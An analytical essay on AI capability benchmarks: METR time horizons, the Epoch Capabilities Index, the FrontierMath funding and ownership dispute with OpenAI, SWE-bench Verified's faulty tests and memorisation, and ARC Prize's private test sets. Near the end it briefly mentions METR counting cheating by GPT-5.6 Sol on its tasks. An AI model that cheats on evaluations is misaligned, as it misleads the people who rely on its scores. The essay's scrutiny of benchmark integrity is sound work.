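Forecasters also use the ECI to estimate time horizons that METR hasn't measured. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI now estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, these rates imply that time horizons double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close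 to METR's own figure. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's time horizons are one of the inputs to the ECI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has relied heavily on METR's series. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. In August 2025, commenters under tdo's post compared the scenario's forecast with the results. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of that month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to about 75%, roughly half the predicted gain.

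One commenter also took GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. He couldn't see how any model would reach that in the remaining months. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% in early 2026, so the scenario was only a few months early on this measure. But the scenario's curve kept getting steeper, and by late 2026 it had AI completing software tasks that take people months, whereas METR's November result was a time horizon of about a week.

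Forecasts of slower progress have done no better. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra soon called her January forecasts for software "much too conservative". In November, METR measured a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. This matched what she had first considered a fairly high outcome for the end of the year but was well below her revised guess, although METR had changed its tasks by then. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

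In these few cases, forecasts that the recent exponential trend would continue have been more accurate than forecasts that it would speed up or slow down. This is some reason to trust the trend for a year or so, but a much weaker reason to extend it to 2028 or beyond, because forecasts for those years can't be checked yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel for predictions instead of extending a trend line. Forecasts of benchmark results are easier to mark right or wrong than forecasts of, for example, when AI will become generally intelligent. But experts may predict a score correctly and still be wrong about what it will mean for the world.

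### What is one point worth?

The essay *General capability* argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so they can't be used to work out whether AI progress is speeding up. Someone who gets six maths questions right out of ten has done better than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better at maths. And on some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally could matter more than all later improvement.

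This objection also applies to the ECI. Suppose three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 150. If we changed the last score to 170, the models would stay in the same order, but steady progress would become an acceleration. Epoch AI prefers the first set of scores because they fit its logistic curve, which is an assumption about how benchmark scores relate to capability. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but also that other things we care about may not rise in step with the ECI.

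Hours are a more natural unit for describing a task, but an extra hour of human work doesn't always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to its difficulty for models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well, so recent growth in time horizons is easier to interpret than growth between 2 and 30 minutes.

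I think the objection succeeds against statements such as "AI is twice as capable as last year", but it is weaker against the claim that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. A quirk in one scale would be unlikely to produce the same acceleration in measures built differently. However, Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check, because maths and programming are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results.

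### Clean tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work. Each comes with complete instructions and, in the older versions, a result that a program can check. Real jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what has happened before. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update included more tasks that need judgement. In one of them, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

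Internal company figures now give some idea of the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. By comparison, a model with a 40-hour time horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would complete about 90% of METR's three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents were also much better at some types of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

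In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the length of real tasks that agents can do with time horizons estimated from the ECI, both at an 80% success rate. He puts the length of real tasks at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes in Google's. The ECI estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, which is still large.

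Naam also argues that the gap is growing quickly, but whether it is depends heavily on the success rate used. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. A curve like METR's, drawn through these figures and October's, puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That length doubled about every five months, which isn't far behind METR's trend. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two ranges of task length, but it suggests that agents are quickly becoming able to do longer real tasks some of the time, and only slowly becoming reliable at them. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder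 work, the figures understate the progress.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

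## Who pays for an independent benchmark, and who owns its questions?

Only experts can write questions that the best models still fail, and experts are expensive. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the original FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes a symposium where mathematicians wrote or improved most of the Tier 4 problems and a panel of experts tested and approved them. Paying mathematicians is also the main cost of FrontierMath: Open Problems, because each unsolved problem needs its own program to check proposed solutions.

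A benchmark also needs a human score for comparison. In March 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $70,000 to Epoch AI, partly to obtain one. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, Epoch AI planned to hold a tournament where mathematicians would attempt some of the problems.

Running the models can be expensive too, now that they can work on one task for days. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* says that many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. On MirrorCode, where agents rebuild whole programs, a single attempt at one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a smaller program almost perfectly for $251. To put a model on the MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI runs it three times on each of 15 programs in each of two programming languages,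 which makes 90 attempts. At $251 an attempt, that would be about $22,600 per model for one benchmark.

AI companies can afford to fund a benchmark, and they need hard tests to compare their own models once the older tests are saturated. A record score on a respected benchmark is also good publicity, as when OpenAI used its FrontierMath score to promote its o3 model. The difficulty is that the company's own models will be tested on the benchmark it paid for.

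### The FrontierMath dispute

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and partnered with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and provided money and technical expertise.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems and can see all of the questions and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, including Google and Anthropic.

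Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting o3 on 20 December. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

The arrangement drew strong criticism in January 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites an online post claiming that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. This matters even if OpenAI's access never raised a score, because someone who is happy to write problems for a nonprofit may not want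 to help an AI company, or may want to charge it more.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness, particularly with the mathematicians, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics were right to want more, because outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such a promise, and a company could keep it and still benefit from the problems. For example, it could test many trial versions of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score.

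Besiroglu said Epoch AI had kept a separate set of problems private so that it could still test models independently. But Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the set. In a fuller clarification later that month, Epoch AI said it was "finalizing" a set of 50 problems, which supports Glazer's account. The protection was also weaker than Besiroglu's statement had suggested, because OpenAI would receive the questions and only the solutions would stay private. OpenAI would own these problems too.

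Epoch AI's account of the contract also changed. The Decoder reported that an agreement had prevented Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's financial support until o3 was announced. In the clarification, Epoch AI confirms that it needed permission to disclose the funding publicly, but adds that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In June 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. So OpenAI shares responsibility for the fact that the public wasn't told, but Epoch AI could at least have told every contributor that an AI company was paying.

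### Has Epoch AI kept its promises?

In its clarification, Epoch AI promised that all future contributors could learn about industry funding and access to the problems before they took part, and that it would publish this information. In June it also promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to give AI companies access on equal terms, either by making a benchmark public or by letting any of them pay to use it. Epoch AI also acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had made people less confident in OpenAI's FrontierMath results.

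Tier 4 came out a month later, but OpenAI had already commissioned it and was again the only AI company with access. Epoch AI kept a larger share of this set private, holding back 20 of the 48 unpublished problems, compared with the solutions to 50 of the original 300.

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a better test of the promises, and so far Epoch AI has kept them. It owns this benchmark outright. The announcement of the pilot, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, discloses a grant from the charity Schmidt Sciences in its first line. Anyone can read the problems, and because they are unsolved, there is no answer key to give a favoured company. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. It promises to offer everyone the same terms and no buyer exclusive access. If a verifier accepts a buyer's solution, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed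 the problem.

When Epoch AI launched the full set in July 2026, OpenAI was the only company that had bought access. Other companies could also buy access, which they couldn't with the original FrontierMath, but Epoch AI was still earning money from the company at the centre of the earlier dispute. Buyers have to ask Epoch AI about access, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the price would deter a smaller developer.

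Epoch AI took no AI company's money for MirrorCode. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reports that METR funded the project, and Epoch AI also discloses the grant. Anyone can download the harness and 22 of the 25 programs, while the other three form a private test set. Most of the benchmark therefore fulfils the promise of equal access, although the public programs may already be in models' training data.

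Both newer benchmarks therefore keep the promises that outsiders can check. It is harder to check whether every contributor knew about the funding before starting work.

OpenAI also still pays for work on the older benchmark. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026, presumably connected with the errors Epoch AI corrected that June. Correcting a wrong answer is fair to every model tested, but other researchers can't check the unpublished answers themselves unless OpenAI agrees to share them.

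### Where the rest of Epoch AI's money comes from

OpenAI is one of several AI companies that have paid Epoch AI. Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024, and xAI and Google DeepMind commissioned tests of their models' mathematical abilities in 2025. Epoch AI ranks models from all four companies. It publishes the amounts of the larger donations it receives but not what its clients pay, so readers can't tell how much it earns from each company.

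Donations provide most of Epoch AI's money, and Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations listed with amounts. Epoch AI could probably afford to lose any one AI company as a client, which makes it easier to publish results that the company dislikes. It would have much more trouble replacing Coefficient Giving, which made the FrontierMath grant as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. A funder with that concern could prefer that certain results get attention, though this pressure differs from that of a company whose product is being ranked.

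Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives Epoch AI a financial interest in the success of the industry it measures.

Google DeepMind's money influenced the Epoch Capabilities Index more directly. The company commissioned the paper in which its researchers and Epoch AI's developed the statistical method behind the index, and Epoch AI then launched the index independently. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, told Epoch AI that the company was using the method to understand its internal models and that this supported many kinds of decisions.

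This arrangement worries me less than the one for FrontierMath. Google DeepMind gets no secret questions from it, and other researchers can examine the published method. The formula is the same for every company's models, so bias is more likely to come from the choice of benchmarks. Adding more image tests, for example, would probably favour some Gemini models. Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks itself, but its commercial relationship with Google DeepMind is still a reason to look closely at which ones it adds.

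### Donations to ARC Prize

François Chollet and Mike Knoop paid for all of ARC Prize's work in 2024. They then sought donations, mainly to develop ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize later announced that five AI companies had become sponsors. The money would pay for more and better games, the software to run them, and work to help researchers use the benchmark.

The ARC Prize Foundation's sponsors agreed to its standard testing policy. Besides its promises about donors, the foundation requires board members and staff to disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models it tests. Anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about testing that company or publishing its results. A panel of three academics reviews the overall policy but doesn't check every result.

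These rules deal with the obvious ways a donor could buy a better score. They can't remove the foundation's interest in keeping its donors, since a company may stop giving after a bad result. Publishing donations at least helps readers judge how large this problem is.

The foundation's fundraising appeals are harder to reconcile with its testing policy, which promises that sponsors will have no special influence over the development of its benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, from early 2025, told potential donors that some of them might join advisory groups and contribute to "next-gen benchmark criteria", and that the largest donors might be invited to join the board. Another version of the appeal repeats these offers and lists Google's $100,000 as the largest donation with a stated amount. The policy is more recent, so the foundation may have withdrawn the offers. If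 it hasn't, a donor could help decide what the next benchmark measures, which may be more valuable to a company than early access to a few questions.

### Free access for METR

METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies. METR says most of its funding comes from donations, including from charitable foundations and people at the trading firm Jane Street, and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies. An earlier rule, which Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, allowed such donations as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

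But METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Its *Featured Research* says that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It calls the free tokens "significant" without saying what they are worth.

METR therefore has no fee to lose if it publishes an unwelcome result, but a company could still withdraw its support. METR might then have to pay for models that its staff use every day. Enough donations could cover that expense, but METR can't buy access to an unreleased model that the company refuses to share.

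### A common fund

AI companies could also pay for testing without choosing who does it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund, to which companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies. Even $10 million is twice what Epoch AI spent on all its work in 2025.

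An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Koivula and Tlaie's main cautionary example is the energy company Enron, which collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and it overlooked signs of fraud.

The comparison applies only partly to today's benchmark organisations. Epoch AI also sells services to companies whose models it ranks, but it gets most of its money from other sources. The danger would be greater for a small evaluator with only one or two AI companies as clients. The fund would help such an evaluator most, because a company could no longer punish it for a bad result by hiring someone else.

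But the companies could still stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, but don't explain what would happen if a large contributor left. Assessors would also still need access to the models, and some might hope to work for the companies later. The proposal includes a protected way to report interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund would have trouble enforcing these safeguards against a company willing to leave.

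Koivula and Tlaie write about assessments of models, so they don't discuss who would own a new benchmark. A fund that paid for one would need to settle ownership before anyone wrote a question. Otherwise its largest contributors could ask for the kind of access OpenAI got to FrontierMath.

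## What does keeping test questions secret protect against, and what does it cost?

A company that has seen a benchmark's questions can get a higher score without building a more capable model. That is why critics objected to OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, and why Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation don't publish the questions behind their headline scores. But secrecy prevents only some of the ways scores can become inflated.

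### How a score becomes inflated

The best-known problem is test material in the training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include the questions and answers of any public benchmark. Truong, Wang and colleagues give an early example in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, the model had probably memorised the old solutions.

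A model with web search can also look up an answer during the test if someone has posted it online. Secrecy prevents this almost completely. When Epoch AI tested three models on FrontierMath by hand in their developers' web apps, it let them search the web, reasoning that nobody had published the problems and that looking up mathematics papers was a fair way to solve them.

Secrecy protects much less against training on close variants, where a company never sees the test questions but trains its model on many tasks of the same kind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 may be an example. In July 2026 it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the benchmark's games had become public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games.

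Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the previous model, Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of this type. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. So the model probably did get better at reasoning, but some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 was probably specific to that kind of game, which hiding the individual games could not have prevented.

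A company can also inflate a score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose it has ten trial versions that would each solve half of a 41-problem test on average. Luck typically moves each score up or down by about 8 percentage points. If each version's luck is independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 62%, with 12 points due to luck.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) disclose a mild form of this selection in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games, reran every game that scored below 80 with Anthropic's Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They fixed this rule in advance, but such reruns can raise the total and never lower it.

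Hidden questions protect against selection only if the developer can't keep submitting new versions. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants feedback from one set of questions while they work, then uses a hidden set for the final ranking. The ARC Prize Foundation tells companies not to treat its tests as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback.

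### SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that failed

For about a year and a half, developers used SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write the fix. Automatic tests, which the model doesn't see, then check whether the fix works and whether the rest of the software still runs. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version, three to each problem, and kept the best 500. The problems, the tests and the original programmers' fixes are all public.

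By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slowdown. It had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked any fault that an engineer found.

The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected many correct fixes. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests failed any solution without a function named get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests covered all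 three, but the model was told about only one.

These percentages apply only to the 138 problems that o3 found hardest, and 59.4% of those is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would therefore score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

Some models did meet the hidden requirements, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had introduced this setting in about version 4.1. Faulty tests and memorization made each other worse, because a model that had memorized the original fix could pass a test that a good programmer would fail.

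OpenAI then checked whether other companies' models had the same advantage. It had GPT-5 prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. A judge model rated how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some problems or fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the exact code of the fix.

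This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result, because OpenAI published examples rather than a rate for each model. OpenAI's competition with the other two companies is also a reason for caution, but anyone can read the same problems and tests and judge whether its examples are fair.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. However, OpenAI reports results on the public part of that benchmark, which may well become contaminated too. For the longer term, it advises having experts write new questions privately. Anyone who posts a test online should password-protect it and include canary strings, which are marker texts that let developers find the test and remove it from their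 training data.

### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation can't keep its questions completely secret, because the leading models run on their developers' computers. To test a model, the foundation has to send each task to the company that made it. It therefore has three sets of tasks with different levels of secrecy.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can download and practise on. Another 55 are semi-private, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, and the foundation uses them to test the large companies' models. It calls them semi-private because it accepts that some may leak over time. The last set is fully private, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as "theoretically free from leakage". The foundation uses this set for its public competition and doesn't send it to AI companies, so it can't use the set to score their models.

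Comparing a system's scores on the public and semi-private sets can reveal that it has memorised the public tasks. When a member of the public submits a system for checking, the foundation accepts the new score only if the two scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the relative difficulty of the two sets varies. In ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, so the foundation expects a higher public score, while in ARC-AGI-2 the sets are closely matched. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a system should do better on the semi-private ones.

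OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the opposite, scoring 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. The gap of less than 6 points would be well within the 15-point limit, yet the public score is nearly double the semi-private one, when it should have been lower. This could be chance, since there are only 25 public games, or OpenAI could have trained on them. The 15-point rule can't show which, because any system that scores below 15% on both sets passes it.

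The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. Companies can practise on the public tasks, so if the semi-private scores start to catch up, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But this warning works only while models still fail many tasks, because scores near 100% leave almost no room for a gap, whether or not anything has leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the benchmark's three generations.

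Replacing the tasks is a stronger defence, and the foundation releases a new version about once a year. The change from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 was especially effective because it replaced grid puzzles with games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, use game theory to explain why a change in the kind of task matters. In their model, a developer wants a high score, while an evaluator wants the developer to build a model that is good at everything society needs. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a hidden collection, the developer does best by improving at everything that might come up. But each round of testing teaches the developer more about what the evaluator tends to ask. The paper derives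 an upper limit on the harm:

shortfall ≤ 4B × m / (m + N)

The shortfall is how much worse the developer's model performs across all the tasks that matter than the best model it could have built. B is the largest possible difference between two models on a single task, m is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far, and N is the number of tasks that matter.

Suppose 1,000 tasks matter and each round reveals ten. After one round the shortfall is at most 4% of B, and after ten rounds it is at most 36%. By round 34 the limit exceeds B, so it no longer guarantees anything. Using fewer tasks per round slows this down but makes each score depend more on luck. Fresh questions from the same collection don't solve the problem, because the developer is learning what kinds of question the collection contains. The evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task it missed.

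The developer in this model cares only about its score, whereas a real company also has to please customers. The ARC Prize Foundation normally lists a commercial AI model on its main leaderboard only if the service that sells it earns more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that a company with that many paying customers is under pressure to make its models good at more than ARC puzzles.

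### Did OpenAI's access raise its FrontierMath score?

The first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 allows a direct check for leakage. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20 and their solutions. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the 28 than on the other 20.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI has (18%), but 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld from the company (50%).

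Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this is. If 20 of the 48 problems were picked at random, they would include, on average, about six of the 15 that the model solved. They would include ten or more in 2.0% of picks. Adding the picks that are at least as unlikely in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 2.7%. So the difference is probably not just luck, but it is the opposite of what leakage would cause.

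The earlier GPT-5 Pro showed a weaker version of the same pattern. It solved eight problems across two runs, five of them from the withheld set. The last row of the table shows, for a hypothetical model that solved 15 problems in total, the smallest imbalance towards OpenAI's problems that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Solved of OpenAI's 28 | Solved of the withheld 20 | Two-sided p |
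|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, either of two runs | 3 | 5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Smallest significant sign of leakage | 13 | 2 | 0.01 |

The GPT-5 Pro result adds little, because GPT-5 Pro attempted the same problems as GPT-5.2 Pro and the two tended to solve the same ones. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any earlier model had solved.

Epoch AI correctly concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but this is weaker than evidence that nothing leaked. The most likely explanation for the pattern is that the withheld problems were easier, which could hide a real advantage from OpenAI's access. Suppose that without any access, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved only 2 of the 28 problems and the same 10 of the 20. The access would then have helped it solve three more problems, and the published result would be the same. The table also shows that this test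 could detect only a very large effect.

Scores from models whose developers had no access to the problems would show how much the two sets differed in difficulty. If Google's models also did much better on the withheld problems, those problems were probably easier for everyone. If they did equally well on both sets, the gap in OpenAI's scores would be harder to explain. Epoch AI could make this comparison, because it ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on all 48 problems alongside GPT-5 Pro, but it reported separate scores for the two sets only for GPT-5 Pro.

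The withheld questions weren't completely secret from OpenAI either. Epoch AI tested both OpenAI models through the ChatGPT website, so the company's servers received all 20 questions, though not the solutions.

One small piece of evidence avoids these difficulties. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, Hass suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. A leaked solution to the original could have helped, but the model couldn't have solved the harder version just by reciting it. Epoch AI could learn more by having authors write new variants of all 28 problems and comparing scores on the originals and the variants.

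Faulty answers could also help show whether a model had seen the stored answers. Epoch AI later corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If a model gave the same wrong answer as the one stored for one of OpenAI's problems, it might have seen that answer. It might also have made the same mistake as the problem's author, so this would be convincing only if it happened several times.

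Later models have made the question less important and harder to test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had no special access to the problems, so a model can do very well without it. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so comparing scores on OpenAI's problems with scores on the withheld ones can no longer reveal anything.

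### What outsiders can't check

The most obvious drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find mistakes. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. In May 2026, it disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the final figure rose to 42%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals in the lower tiers, in addition to the 19 problems affected in Tier 4.

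For a year and a half, forecasters relied on scores from a test with far more errors than they knew. Epoch AI did find some earlier, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, when it discovered faults in two problems that had caused several OpenAI models to lose credit. But Epoch AI was a small organisation checking its own work, and OpenAI was the only company that could also check most of the answers.

Publishing the questions might not have exposed the errors sooner. SWE-bench Verified was public and developers used it constantly, but OpenAI still took 18 months to publish its audit. Openness made a clearer difference afterwards, because readers can check the audit's findings themselves. For example, they can open the problem about get_annotation and see that the description never mentions that name. They can't check Epoch AI's corrections to private problems this way.

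The ARC Prize Foundation has a partial substitute for outside checking. It had two to ten members of the public attempt each candidate task for ARC-AGI-2, and kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. A task that passes is unlikely to be impossible or to have a wrong stored answer. Doing the same would be expensive for Epoch AI, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours.

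Outsiders also can't judge whether secret questions test what the benchmark's owner thinks they test. Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote two Tier 4 problems, confirmed that OpenAI's models had solved both validly, but noted that they had used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. He could tell because he knew the problems, but anyone who saw only the score would naturally assume that the models had done the mathematics he had in mind.

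Secrecy also means outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the questions. Truong and colleagues worry most about companies that build a private benchmark, rank models on it, and sell access or advice to the firms they rank. Such a company could make the test favour its clients without anyone noticing. Truong and colleagues rate Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, as only moderately trusted. The US government's tests of face-recognition software also use secret data, but they rate trust in those tests as high because the tester is neutral and publishes detailed reports.

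One proposal is to keep a benchmark's content private, mainly its questions and answers, but make its design public. The design includes which ability the test measures and the evidence that scores reflect that ability. The proposal is modeled on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs the SAT, guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

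This is sensible advice, but it would not have prevented the errors in FrontierMath. Epoch AI already publishes its method and a few sample problems, and readers could not have learned from either that so many of the other problems needed attention. The most useful addition would be the recommended evidence about what scores mean, such as a study of whether models that score higher on FrontierMath are more useful to working mathematicians.

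Truong and colleagues also contradict themselves about scoring rules, listing them in one place as something to hide and in another as something to publish. Publishing them seems better, because METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on how METR counted cheating. But according to Truong and colleagues' own game theory, developers can use a public design to learn which kinds of task to train for.

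A benchmark's owner could reduce the problem of hidden errors by publishing questions after replacing them. Outsiders could then check the answers and decide how far to trust the owner's next test. Epoch AI would need OpenAI's permission to publish the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owns.

### Secrecy needs the developer's help

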